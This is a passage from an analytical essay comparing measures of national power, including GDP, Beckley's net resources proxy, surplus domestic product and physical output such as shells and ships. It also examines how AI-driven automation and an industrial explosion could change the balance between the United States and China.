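When the follower acted earlier, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps that involved an intelligence explosion. In a summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma concludes that weak action early does more than strong action late. The simulations support this better for intelligence explosions than for slower routes. On the slower routes, strong denial worked about equally well at a range of early starting points, and the strength of the denial made a large difference.

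The simulated policies may also have done poorly against an intelligence explosion because they are mild. Strong denial lowers *a* by only 0.06, while *a* can be as high as 0.50. A cut of 0.06 would turn a positive value negative in about 12 percent of draws, close to the share of cases in which the policy worked.

The most important assumption is that AI can replace human labor perfectly. In the model, effective labor per person is 1 plus the amount of AI labor, adjusted for its productivity, so a country can keep adding AI without running short of people. If some tasks still need humans, each addition of AI raises output by less, and the feedback through deployment weakens. Sytsma works out the equations for that case and concludes that a decisive advantage would still be possible, though its timing would probably change.

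The model also assumes that AI is reliable and stays under control, and it leaves out alliances and third countries. It holds the feedback strengths constant, so catching up gets no easier as the gap widens. Sytsma notes that if catching up did get easier, a runaway lead would level off at a large but finite gap.

### The comparison with the Great Divergence

*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, considers whether AI could cause another "Great Divergence" like that of the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing countries began to grow much faster than the rest. The Council ranks the United States first on most measures of AI investment, performance and adoption, China second and the European Union third. It puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 74 percent in May 2025, although the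 gap in performance between countries' best models was fairly small.

The growth forecasts that the Council collects are too low to imply that one country would become dominant. Apart from one extreme case, the forecast increases in GDP from AI range from about 1 to 45 percent, mostly over a decade. If the United States gained the full 45 percent and no other country gained anything, its share of world output would rise from 25 to 33 percent, well short of the half that Davidson requires. The EU's share changed by more than that between 1980 and 2025, falling from 27 to 14 percent, without any comparable revolution.

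In the extreme case, which the economist Robin Hanson modeled in a 2001 paper, machines can do every human task and the economy grows by 45 percent a year. If the United States grew at that rate while every other economy stood still, it would pass half of world output in about three years. But such growth requires AGI, which the Council of Economic Advisers largely leaves out of its analysis. The Council's evidence has little bearing on whether such growth will begin, though it shows that the United States is well placed if it does.

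The Industrial Revolution is also a weak precedent for permanent dominance by one country. Britain tried to keep its industrial technology from spreading, according to Sytsma's summary, but other countries caught up.

### Whether an economic lead would be enough to coerce

Sytsma writes that a decisive economic advantage "is not a claim about coercive dominance" and leaves open whether it would bring military power. The model could not answer that question because each economy in it produces a single good, with no distinction between civilian and military output.

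If the GDP gap is large enough, how well each country converts GDP into power hardly matters. A leader with 100 times its rival's GDP that spent a tenth of its output on hardware would spend ten times the rival's entire GDP every year. In a war of attrition, no plausible advantage in organization could make up for that. Conversion matters more when the lead is only 30 percent, which is far smaller than the sixfold difference in conversion between Countries A and B. Many of the diverging runs in Sytsma's simulation end with a lead of about 30 percent.

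An enormous economy may not protect a country from harm, because its growth does not make a rival's nuclear missiles less destructive. In the worked example, the follower's own economy grows tenfold. To coerce a nuclear-armed rival safely, the leader would need some way to find, disable or intercept its weapons. Economic growth could pay for the research, but GDP would not measure the resulting technical lead.

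In Forethought's 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead, which would be enough for military dominance. One way to get that number is from past growth. If output doubles about every 30 years, a country with twice its rival's GDP is where the rival would be 30 years later.

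A lead in GDP can be converted into years of technological lead only if the larger economy is larger because its technology is better. The United States has an economy eight times the size of Britain's, which would convert to a 90-year lead, but it is plainly not 90 years ahead. The conversion is more reasonable for two rivals that start out similar and diverge because one invents faster. Even then, 30 years of progress at the old pace might take only months during rapid growth, so the leader would have to build and deploy the new weapons before its rival made the same discoveries.

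### Whether rivals would wait

Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. The world wars suggest this is a large omission, since Germany and Japan tried to win before opponents with greater resources could mobilize. A country that expects to fall behind has a similar reason to act early. In the worked example, the follower has more than half the leader's output at t = 0.8 but only an eleventh at t = 0.9, so a government that waited for a clear gap in GDP would have little time left to act.

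Whether governments would act sooner depends partly on what they expect from AI. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another RAND study, describes the conditions that could tempt a state to attack before a rival gains an advantage. According to the newsletter Import AI's account of the study, the danger is greater if leaders believe AI will be very powerful. Even mistaken forecasts of runaway growth could therefore make an attack more likely.

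The follower would not need to win a full-scale war. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses mutually assured AI malfunction, a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang under which states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Sabotaging data centers or power supplies could slow a much larger economy at modest cost, particularly while its growth still depended on a few sites.

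*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurances between the great powers. The country leading in AI could reassure its rivals by letting them buy its AI and share in the growth, but this would also help them catch up. Keeping the technology to itself would protect its lead but give rivals a stronger reason to attack while they still could.

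## The case for subtracting what a population consumes

In the arguments about growth, all of a country's output counts as available for competition with its rivals. But some of that output has to feed the population, so a country with a billion people may have a huge GDP and little to spare. Beckley argues that GDP exaggerates the power of such countries because it does not subtract three kinds of cost.

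Production costs are what a country uses up or damages in making its output. GDP does not deduct pollution, for example, and a new apartment block adds to GDP even if it stands empty. Welfare costs are what it takes to feed, house, heal and educate the population. Security costs are what it takes to police the country and guard its borders. Net resources are what remains after these three costs, and Beckley thinks only net resources give a state power over others.

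### China in the Opium Wars

When the First Opium War began in 1839, China's GDP was more than twice Britain's and its army had about 800,000 men. Britain sent about 7,000 men at first, and reinforcements had raised that to perhaps 20,000 by the end of the war. Chinese officials had destroyed opium that British merchants were smuggling into the country, and Britain wanted compensation and more open trade. British ships attacked ports along the coast. In 1842 British forces entered the Yangtze River and took the city where the Grand Canal crosses the river, which cut the main route for grain to Beijing. China then gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars.

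Welfare costs explain part of the defeat. Most Chinese families farmed small plots and ate much of what they grew, which left little for the state to tax. Security costs explain another part. The army's 800,000 men served mainly in small garrisons across the empire, where they guarded prisons and granaries and put down revolts. The government could not gather them on the coast without leaving other provinces unpoliced, and troops from the interior took weeks or months to arrive. This problem worsened during the Second Opium War of 1856 to 1860, because China was also fighting the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war that killed at least 20 million people. British and French troops entered Beijing in 1860.

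The case does not isolate the effect of these costs, because Britain also had better guns, had steamships that could tow sailing warships upriver, and was better at raising money. *State Finance and National Power* (Suri, 2016) compares how Britain, China and the United States financed the state, and the comparison suggests a rival explanation. China may have had more to spare than its government could take, since the government collected only a few percent of national output in taxes, while Britain collected several times that share and could borrow cheaply.

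### A formula for net resources

Nobody has figures for all these costs in every country over two centuries, so Beckley uses a proxy, GDP multiplied by GDP per head. GDP represents a country's size, and GDP per head represents its efficiency.

The proxy equals GDP squared divided by population. If two countries have equal GDP and one has twice as many people, its score is half the other's. China in 1839 had about 15 times Britain's population. If its GDP was twice Britain's, its score was 27 percent (4/15) of Britain's. Estimates of Chinese output from that time are rough, though, and squaring GDP magnifies any error. If Chinese GDP was four times Britain's, the two countries' scores were almost equal.

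Germany and Russia, a simpler case, had similar GDPs before World War I, but Russia had about two and a half times as many people, so Germany's score was about two and a half times as high. Germany forced Russia out of the war in 1918 while also fighting in the west. Harrison's account of hungry Russian towns fits the same explanation.

### How well the formula predicts winners

Beckley tested the proxy on 54 wars with one country on each side, and on 276 disputes between states. The table shows how often the side with the higher score won.

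| Measure | 54 wars | 276 disputes |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 68% | 64% |
| CINC | 70% | 64% |
| GDP × GDP per head | 78% | 70% |

Political scientists have used the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) since the 1970s. A country's score is the average of its shares of the world's military spending, troops, population, urban population, iron and steel production, and energy use.

Of 54 wars, 68 percent is about 37 and 78 percent is about 42, a difference of five. If GDP and the proxy disagreed only about five wars and the proxy was right about all of them, that would still be fairly weak evidence that the proxy is better, because five coin flips all land on the same side about 6 percent of the time. If they disagreed about eleven wars and the proxy was right about eight, luck alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 23 percent of the time.

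The two measures can disagree only when the side with the larger GDP also has the lower income per head, and a few countries probably account for many such wars. China, for example, fought Britain from 1839 to 1842, France in 1884 and 1885, and Japan in 1894 and 1895. China's weaknesses were much the same each time, so counting the wars separately comes close to counting the same evidence three times. The result for disputes is stronger because the gap is about 17 cases, although the same countries may appear repeatedly in that sample too.

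Beckley also reran 24 published studies, replacing their measures of power with the proxy, and the statistical models fitted the data better in most of them. This suggests that the proxy is useful for research. It is weaker evidence about who can coerce whom, because a model can fit better for many reasons.

The faults of CINC are easier to demonstrate. Extra people raise a country's score even if they are too poor to contribute anything to a war, and each extra city dweller counts twice. Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Power of Nations*, point out that CINC shows China overtaking the United States in 1995. It also greatly overstated Soviet strength before 1990, which they attribute to the Soviet Union's enormous military effort. Scores can also change just because a country splits up or a new one joins the list. Since such a flawed index still did slightly better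 than GDP on the 54 wars, that test is a poor way to choose between measures.

### Surplus domestic product

Another approach is to subtract the cost of keeping people alive directly. Anders, Markowitz and Fariss (2020), in *Bread Before Guns or Butter*, divide GDP into subsistence income, which covers the population's basic needs, and surplus income, which a country can spend on weapons or on a better life. They call the second part surplus domestic product (SDP). The notes to Our World in Data's *Military expenditure (% of GDP)* (2026) give the formula:

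SDP = GDP − (365 × daily subsistence cost × population)

The main version sets subsistence at $3 per person per day, or $1,095 a year. If subsistence exceeds GDP, SDP is zero.

The table applies both formulas to two imaginary countries, with subsistence at 6 per person per year.

| | Country C | Country D |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1,000 | 600 |
| Population | 100 | 20 |
| GDP per head | 10 | 30 |
| Subsistence | 600 | 120 |
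| SDP | 400 | 480 |
| GDP × GDP per head | 10,000 | 18,000 |

Country C has the larger GDP, but Country D leads by 20 percent on SDP and by 80 percent on the proxy.

If both economies double while their populations stay the same, Country C's SDP rises to 1,400 and Country D's to 1,080, so C takes the lead. On the proxy, D still leads by 80 percent, with 72,000 to C's 40,000. The results differ because SDP deducts a fixed amount per person, which matters less as people grow richer. The proxy has no such deduction, so a populous country's relative disadvantage never shrinks if both economies grow at the same rate.

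Using SDP instead of GDP makes the most difference for poor countries. If a country with an income of $1,500 per head spends 3 percent of GDP on its military, it spends $45 per person, or 11 percent of its surplus of $405 per person. For a country with an income of $50,000 per head, the same 3 percent of GDP is about 3 percent of its surplus.

Anders and colleagues found that SDP captured the distribution of power resources better than GDP did. They also tested the theory that states decide how heavily to arm partly based on that distribution, and found mixed support for it in statistical models that used GDP but strong support in models that used SDP. This is evidence that governments respond to one another's surplus, although it counts in SDP's favor only if the theory is right. These results don't show whether the country with the larger surplus wins.

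A single subsistence figure for the whole world is also crude. Lindgren (2015), in *The elusive quest for the subsistence line*, argues that the lowest income that can sustain a population varies with several factors. People in cold countries, for example, need more fuel and clothing. The choice of figure matters a great deal for the poorest places. India's income before World War I was probably near or below $1,095 per head, which would leave little or no surplus, yet India sent more than a million soldiers and laborers overseas during the war.

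Fisunoglu and colleagues object to the idea behind SDP because they think governments can mobilize people effectively at any level of income. They cite North Vietnam, which was far poorer than South Vietnam. They prefer to multiply GDP by an index of political capacity, which combines life expectancy with how much tax a government collects relative to the most it could collect. Income per head explains only 18 percent of the variation in that index. In Harrison's regressions for the world wars, however, richer countries mobilized a larger share of their output and their men. North Vietnam is also an imperfect counterexample because the Soviet Union and China supplied many of its weapons, so it did not have to pay for the war out of its own surplus.

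For today's great powers, Fisunoglu and colleagues found that SDP gives about the same ranking as GDP. Subsistence is too small a share of output in the United States and China to change their order. At $3 a day, it costs about $0.4 trillion a year for 340 million Americans and about $1.5 trillion for 1.4 billion Chinese. Subtracting it lowers American GDP, about $30 trillion at PPP, by about 1 percent and Chinese GDP, about $40 trillion, by about 4 percent, which leaves China well ahead.

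### Whether China is far behind

In his 2018 book *Unrivaled*, Beckley reached the opposite conclusion about China. According to the reviews in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, he found that the United States had five to ten times China's net military assets and that the American lead in wealth was growing by trillions of dollars a year. He expected the United States to remain the only superpower for many decades.

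The proxy also puts the United States ahead, but the size of the lead depends on the exchange rate. The American score is about 2.3 times China's if Chinese GDP is measured at purchasing power parity ($40 trillion), and about ten times China's if it is measured at market rates (about $19 trillion). Using purchasing power parity roughly doubles Chinese GDP, and because the proxy squares GDP, China's score rises about fourfold.

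Emma Ashford, a reviewer in the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, objects that the proxy does not measure the security costs that Beckley considers so important. A country's score would stay the same if it needed twice as many police. She also says he counts these costs inconsistently, because he includes domestic security in China's military burden but leaves out the American National Guard and a fund that paid for American wars.

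Another reviewer, Joshua Shifrinson, asks how large a disadvantage in net resources has to be before it matters. By Beckley's figures, the United States had nearly nine times the Soviet Union's net stocks, yet the Soviet Union competed with it for more than forty years. Shifrinson adds that the United States once felt comfortable sailing an aircraft carrier through the Taiwan Strait, and now looks for ways to defend the region from farther away. That change would be hard to explain if China's costs had kept it weak.

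Beckley replies that China is weaker than the Soviet Union was. Both had economies about 60 percent the size of America's in dollars, but Soviet income per head was half the American level and China's was a fifth, so the Soviet Union's proxy score was 30 percent of America's and China's was 12 percent. He also points out that the Soviet Union outspent the United States on defense, had comparable technology in many military fields, and fielded an army that might have overrun central Europe. These points are reasonable, but most concern how the Soviet Union used its resources, which net resources do not measure.

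Confident forecasts in either direction have held up poorly since 2018. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank that publishes an annual Asia Power Index, predicted that China would be Asia's most powerful country by 2030, according to the South China Morning Post's *The Trump effect*. In the 2024 index, the institute instead judged that China's power was "plateauing" below America's, although the United States had lost ground in military capability (Lowy Institute, 2024).

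By November 2026 the US lead over China was the smallest since the index began. The United States scored 78.9 overall and China 73.6 (Shen, 2026, *China narrows US lead in Asia power index*). The US military lead had also shrunk to its smallest since 2018 (Ng, 2026, *China closes military gap with US, reshaping balance of power in Asia*).

The United States is therefore still ahead, as Beckley expected, but a lead of 5.3 points does not suggest that it has no rivals. The index is an imperfect check on his forecast because it covers only Asia, where China benefits from being close by, and because it includes diplomatic and cultural influence. It also gives his formula very little weight. The Lowy Institute's *Economic capability 2035* (2026) uses forecasts of GDP times GDP per head as one indicator, weighted at 0.83 percent, so a country that went from the lowest possible score to the highest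 on that indicator would gain less than one point overall.

The institute attributed the narrowing more to American mistakes than to Chinese advances. Shen reports that a war in the Middle East used up American weapons and drew forces away from Asia. *United States stumbles* (Marston and Sato, 2026) links that war, against Iran, to the largest recorded fall in American diplomatic influence. Running short of missiles barely changes a country's net resources, but it can greatly reduce what the country can threaten to do over the next year.

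### When machines do the work

Both formulas assume that people are the main thing an economy has to maintain. If AI and robots did most of the work, the cost of food would fall as a share of output and the cost of replacing machines would rise.

GDP leaves out the electricity that firms buy to run their machines, but it includes the full price of a new chip that replaces a worn-out one. Country E has 20 people, a GDP of 1,000, and machines worth 2,000 that last four years. Its SDP is 880 and its proxy score is 50,000, five times Country C's. But it has to spend 500 a year replacing machines to keep its output from falling. That leaves 380 after food and replacements, slightly less than Country C's 400 if C has few machines to replace.

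An analyst can correct for this by subtracting subsistence from net domestic product, which is GDP minus the wear on machines and buildings. The correction matters less in a short war, since a country can put off replacing machines but cannot stop feeding people. Country E could put all 880 into a war for a year, but if its machines were evenly spread in age, a quarter of them would have worn out by the end of that year, and its output would start to drop.

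The proxy can also exaggerate the burden of a larger population. If Country E's population doubled and its machines still produced everything, the extra food would cost 120, or 12 percent of GDP, but the country's proxy score would fall by half. High income per head went with productive farms and capable administrators in the world wars, but in an automated economy it could simply mean that a country has many machines and few people.

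The proxy can already misrank countries that live on oil and gas. Qatar has a GDP of roughly $400 billion at PPP and about 3 million people, while Pakistan has roughly $1.6 trillion and 250 million people. Qatar's proxy score is about five times Pakistan's, although Pakistan has nuclear weapons and one of the world's largest armies. SDP ranks Pakistan well ahead of Qatar.

Automation could also change which countries have the heaviest costs. Mauro Gilli, the third reviewer in the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, suggests that China's shrinking workforce could become an asset if machines replaced workers, while the United States would have to find jobs or incomes for a growing population. Beckley answers that China is less prepared for this because it depends more on low-skilled employment and its people have had less schooling. Those disadvantages would matter while people still had to retrain for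 new work. If machines could do nearly everything, schooling would matter less than how much each government had to pay people who no longer earned wages, and few governments could hold that payment to $3 a day.

AI might reduce security costs too. A government that used software to watch its population could move some police and soldiers to other duties, and its power abroad would grow even if GDP, SDP and the proxy all stayed the same.

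## The case for counting physical output, and AI that runs factories

GDP, net resources and surplus domestic product are all measured in money. A government with a large surplus can still run short of shells if its factories cannot make enough and nobody abroad will sell them. Advocates of counting physical output therefore count goods and the equipment that makes them, such as tons of steel, machine tools and shipyards. They expect these counts to predict military force better than any dollar total.

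Raw tonnage can be a misleading measure of power. The CINC index, which gives iron and steel a sixth of its weight, greatly overstated Soviet strength. In a more careful version of the argument, power depends on whether a country can make everything a weapon requires, and on how many of those weapons it can make in a year. By that standard, the AI that would add most to power is AI that controls factories, machines and robots.

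### Shell production in the Ukraine war

In June 2025 Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, said NATO's economy was 25 times the size of Russia's, at $50 trillion to $2 trillion, but Russia was making four times as much ammunition. Jones (2025) checked the ammunition claim in *Is Russia producing a year's worth of NATO ammunition in three months?* and found that it roughly matched estimates for 2024. Russia had produced or refurbished about 4.5 million rounds, while Europe and the United States had produced about 1.2 million. Per dollar of GDP, Russia's output was over 90 times as high.

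These figures probably exaggerate the gap. One source for the 4.5 million is Estonia's foreign intelligence service, which counts mortar, tank and rocket rounds as artillery ammunition. The service's *Russia expands large-calibre ammunition production and stockpiles for potential future conflicts* puts Russian output in 2025 at about 7 million rounds, of which 3.4 million were for howitzers, the guns that fire most of NATO's shells. If howitzer rounds were also about half of the total in 2024, Russia made roughly 2.2 million of them, less than twice NATO's output. Per dollar of GDP, that is still about 45 times NATO's output.

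NATO has since been catching up. In a July 2026 speech released by NATO (2026), Rutte projected that the alliance would be able to make about 4 million artillery shells a year by 2027, almost twice as many as in 2025. That implies a little over 2 million in 2025, well below Russia's 3.4 million howitzer rounds. This figure is hard to reconcile with Rutte's claim in an earlier speech, released by NATO (2025), that Russia no longer made more ammunition than all the allies together. He gave no figures for that claim, so he may have been counting different kinds of ammunition.

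Part of the gap reflects different priorities. Rutte says that Russia spends almost half its national budget on the war, whereas NATO countries are not fighting it themselves and rely more on aircraft and guided missiles. When they decided they needed more shells, they were able to buy new production lines. The shell figures therefore show that GDP is a poor guide to how many shells a country can fire this year, but they are weaker evidence about how many it could make if it made them a priority.

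North Korea is a better example for the physical view. It has one of the world's poorest economies but large stocks of shells and factories to make them. The Estonian service estimates that Russia has acquired 5 to 7 million rounds from North Korea and Iran since 2023, while media reports citing South Korean intelligence put the number from North Korea alone at 12 million. According to Ukrainian assessments, about half of the ammunition Russian artillery fired in Ukraine in the second half of 2025 was North Korean.

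Analysts disagree about why Russia still needs these imports. Zayakin (2026), in *Explosive growth*, used freight data to show that Russian explosives production had tripled since before the war, and concluded that this was still too little for the front. The Estonian service thinks Russia is probably also rebuilding its reserves. It estimates that Russia uses 10,000 to 15,000 rounds a day. That is 3.7 to 5.5 million a year, less than Russia makes.

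Higher output has not brought Russia faster advances. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine Solved Its Artillery Problem*, reports that Russian advances are down by two-thirds from 2024. One reason he gives is that Ukraine now gets the roughly one million shells a year it needs, half from its own factories and the rest from allies. If a defender can hold with a million shells against an attacker that makes more than three times as many, output matters mainly until an army has enough.

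### Why military spending needs its own exchange rate

Russia paid about 1 trillion roubles (€10.6 billion) for the ammunition it bought in 2025, or roughly €1,500 a round. An older type of 152 mm shell costs the Russian state less than €1,050. The consulting firm Bain & Company estimated that a 152 mm shell costs $1,000 to produce, while NATO's 155 mm equivalent costs $4,000. Comparing budgets at market exchange rates would therefore understate Russia's shell purchases by a factor of about four.

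Ordinary PPP does not solve the problem, because it reflects the prices of all goods and services in an economy, including haircuts and rent. A military PPP would use only the prices of what armed forces buy. The table shows how to calculate one for an imaginary Country F with a military budget of $100 billion.

| | Spending ($ billion) | Local price as a share of the US price | Cost of the same things in the US ($ billion) |
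|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers' pay | 40 | 1/4 | 160 |
| Locally made shells and vehicles | 40 | 1/2 | 80 |
| Imported chips and engines | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | | 260 |

Country F's budget buys what would cost the United States $260 billion, so the conversion factor is 2.6. The factor would be lower if the country spent more on imports and less on soldiers.

Merchant ships show how much the factor can vary between products. The OECD (2026) examined 1,777 ship orders from 2020 to 2024. Chinese-built ships were about 5 percent cheaper than those from other major shipbuilding countries for liquefied gas carriers, nearly 10 percent cheaper for mid-sized container ships and about 14 percent cheaper for the largest product tankers. Average earnings in Chinese manufacturing were less than a third of Korea's, but wages are only part of what a ship costs. Ordinary PPP roughly doubles the size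 of China's economy, while a price gap of 10 percent would justify raising its spending on ships by only 11 percent. Warships might need a larger adjustment, particularly when Chinese yards are compared with American ones.

Low prices can also leave out part of the cost. The Estonian service says that Russia's state-owned arms firms sacrifice profit to sell shells cheaply and survive on subsidies, so the state bears some of the cost separately. A military PPP adjustment also depends on the two countries buying the same thing. If the cheaper shell is less accurate, or the cheaper soldier has had less training, the adjustment will overstate the country's strength.

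### Factories and shipyards in China and the United States

The United States has a much larger economy than China at market exchange rates, but China leads in manufacturing. According to World Bank data cited by Aris (2026) in *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing*, China accounts for about 28 percent of the world's manufacturing value added and the United States for about 17 percent, down from 22 percent in 2004. ITIF's *China Now Produces Nearly One-Quarter of Global Output in Advanced Industries* (2026) reports that China also leads the United States in the most advanced industries taken together.

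Value added is still measured in money, so these shares have some of the same problems as GDP. A factory that makes expensive medicines can add more value than one that makes trucks, though the trucks may be more useful to an army.

Shipbuilding statistics come closer to counting physical output. The usual unit is compensated gross tonnage, which adjusts a ship's size for the work needed to build it. By that measure, China built more than half of the ships delivered in 2025, according to the OECD. CSIS's *Are U.S. Policies Eroding China’s Dominance in Shipbuilding?* puts the American share of commercial shipbuilding in 2024 at 0.1 percent. One Chinese state-owned company built more commercial tonnage that year than the American industry has built since the Second World War.

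Merchant ships matter to a navy partly because the same yards can build warships. CSIS's *China Dominates the Shipbuilding Industry* reports that foreign companies buy 75 percent of the ships from China's dual-use yards, which brings in revenue and technology. The Maritime Executive's *China Continued Shipbuilding Dominance in 2025 Raking in Most Orders* (2026) adds that China builds warships with the same docks and trained workers. Foreign orders therefore help pay for docks and skills that the Chinese navy can use.

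The American share of 0.1 percent is nevertheless a bad measure of American sea power. The United States builds its warships in separate yards and has the world's most capable fleet, though much of it is decades old. Its position also looks better when its allies are counted. According to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), China, South Korea and Japan built 91 percent of the tonnage completed in 2025, so two American allies have most of the capacity that China lacks. As in the world wars, the value of physical output depends on which countries join which side. But Korean and Japanese yards are within range of Chinese missiles.

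### Input-output tables and the search for bottlenecks

Shells, ships and steel each come from a single industry, but that industry depends on many others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s to study these connections. Each table records what every industry buys from every other.

Suppose that a dollar's worth of shells requires 40 cents of steel, a dollar of steel requires 20 cents of electricity, and a dollar of electricity requires 10 cents of steel for repairs to power stations. If an army orders $100 million of shells, the shell factories need $40 million of steel. The steelworks then need electricity, and the power stations need a little more steel. With S for steel and E for electricity, in millions of dollars:

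- S = 40 + 0.1E
- E = 0.2S

The solution is S = 40.8 and E = 8.2. If steelworks can spare only $20 million of steel, the army will get about half the shells it ordered, regardless of how much money it has.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) describes how American planners used the method. In 1945 Leontief projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners, who were worried about war with the Soviet Union, then funded the tables to learn how fast industry could switch back to making weapons.

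Even a detailed table can miss a bottleneck inside an industry. Russia needs concentrated nitric acid, or a mixture of nitric and sulfuric acids, to make the nitrocellulose in gunpowder. The Estonian service says that only one Russian plant makes the mixture and only two make the concentrated acid in quantity. These plants would be a tiny part of the chemicals row in a national table, but losing them would disrupt the whole ammunition industry. Europe had a similar weakness in 2025, when Jones reported that a single factory in Poland was making TNT.

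Tables can also make bottlenecks look worse than they are, because they assume that each product always needs the same inputs. Russia used to rely almost entirely on Central Asian cotton to make nitrocellulose, but it has since learned to make some nitrocellulose from its own wood and flax.

Revenue is an even less reliable guide than output. Meneguzzo, Minniti and Pili (2026), in *Russia’s munitions race will be decided by the slowest layer*, note that Russia's fossil fuel export revenue rose 14 percent in October 2026, after Ukrainian strikes had reduced refining for months. They suggest asking whether production and imports can keep up with what the army uses, with stocks covering any temporary shortfall.

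### How fast an automated economy could grow

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses input-output tables to examine what would happen if machines did all the work. The result could be an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows very fast once machines can build and operate more machines without human labor.

A simple version has one kind of machine. A stock of 100 machines makes 80 new ones in a year, and 10 of the old ones wear out. If the economy puts every new machine to work, it has 170 after one year and 289 after two, so the stock doubles in 1.3 years. If people consume half of what the machines make, only 40 new machines go to work. Ten of those replace worn-out ones, so the stock grows by 30 percent a year and doubles in 2.6 years.

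Real economies do not grow like this because machines need people to run them. If each machine needs one worker and the country has 100 workers and 100 machines, the next 70 machines will stand idle. Binder says this is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Robots and AI would remove that limit, as in Davidson's model of growth.

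Binder applies this reasoning to the 2017 US tables, which cover 402 industries. His more technical account, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses 398 of them, along with data on how much equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out, and adds two new sectors, for robots and data centers. He then uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the mix of industries that lets them all grow together at the fastest possible rate.

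The table converts his growth rates into doubling times, in years. Each row keeps the costs in the rows above it.

| | Plants run as they do now | Plants run around the clock, with stops for maintenance | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Delays in construction and installation | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
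| Some output goes to consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

In Binder's headline result, output would double about once a year, or every 20 months if half of it went to consumption. The full set of results supports a range of doubling times from under a year to three years. Even three years would be far faster than the 35 years it takes an economy growing at 2 percent a year to double.

Binder expects labor to add little to the doubling time because robots would be cheap. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labor that costs $30 an hour does about $260,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. The number of robots would grow more slowly than that, since the economy would also have to build the factories, mines and power stations they depend on. In Binder's technical results, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to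 1.5 years when plants run around the clock, though he writes that such a rise would not affect growth significantly.

In the fastest-growing economy, construction, machinery, metals, vehicles and electronics would make up about 62 percent of output, compared with about 10 percent of American output now. A country's present GDP is therefore a poor measure of how close it is to this kind of growth. China has more heavy industry and might start closer, but Binder's international comparison doesn't include it because it covers only OECD countries.

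A larger industrial base would not protect China for long against a rival that automated first. China's manufacturing value added is about 1.6 times America's, and an economy that doubles every year grows by that factor in roughly eight or nine months. Binder notes that a two-year head start would mean four times the production.

Binder estimates that, starting from today's economy, overall production would take several years to double and electricity generation about four years. Prices of machinery and other physical goods would rise at first as investors competed for them. Later, prices would fall so far that Binder does not try to express the growth as GDP.

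### AI-directed workers, then robots

Binder starts with AI that can do all human work. Davidson and Rose Hadshar consider what AI could do for production before robots are good enough. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note, divides the process into three stages:

1. AI directs human workers. It watches them through cameras and microphones, advises them as they work, and plans production across whole factories.
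2. Robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories.
3. Very small machines build things atom by atom. Smaller machines can copy themselves faster, so the number of machines might double in days or weeks.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a factor of two for more productive workers, three for better-run firms and two for office workers who move into manual jobs. The evidence for the first two factors is that the best workers and firms already produce that much more than the average.

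Tenfold seems too high for factories that keep their current machines. The best firms may do better partly because they have better equipment or products, which AI advice alone cannot provide. In Binder's model, running every American plant every hour of the week only slightly more than doubles the growth rate, so existing machines could probably make two or three times as much as they do now. Even a doubling would matter greatly in a war, and it would favor countries that already have many factories and factory workers.

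For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double in about a year at first. One of their methods uses data from American manufacturing, where value added in 2022 was about half the value of the physical capital. That ratio suggests a doubling time of two years, which continuous operation and better management could shorten to a year or less. This agrees with Binder's result but does not independently confirm it, since they credit him with suggesting the approach.

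They expect growth to speed up as robots get cheaper. In most industries they looked at, total production has to double between one and ten times before costs halve. They guess that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. For the final stage, they base the maximum growth rate on biology: rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. These animals show that fast self-copying is physically possible, but not that a machine able to rebuild an industrial economy could do it.

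### What factories can do without people today

The number of robots is currently growing far more slowly. Davidson and Hadshar report that the world's stock most recently doubled over six years, which is about 12 percent a year. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, more than half of them in China. Most industrial robots repeat movements that engineers have programmed in advance, and this programming is expensive unless a factory makes many copies of the same thing.

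Factories that run almost without people existed before modern AI. Since the early 2000s, the Japanese company Fanuc has operated a plant where robots build other robots for weeks at a time with hardly anyone present. People still design the products, repair the machines and handle anything unusual. AI would add the most if it could take over those jobs, because a plant could then change products without months of reprogramming.

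AI is starting to make robots more flexible. According to Binder, by August 2026 robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and large language models could direct robot arms and fly drones. The Chinese company Unitree was selling a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500. These skills are useful but fall far short of what maintaining a steelworks requires.

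Ukraine's drone industry shows how much a country can make without such automation. Ukraine made more than 2 million drones in 2024, by its government's count. Workers assembled many of them by hand in small workshops, often from Chinese motors, batteries and electronics. The drones were simple enough to make in huge numbers, and front-line units could quickly report what worked. Russia has a similar strength at larger scale. *Rebuilding to Reconquer* (Bergmann, 2026) finds that Russia can rapidly expand production of weapons that have worked in battle.

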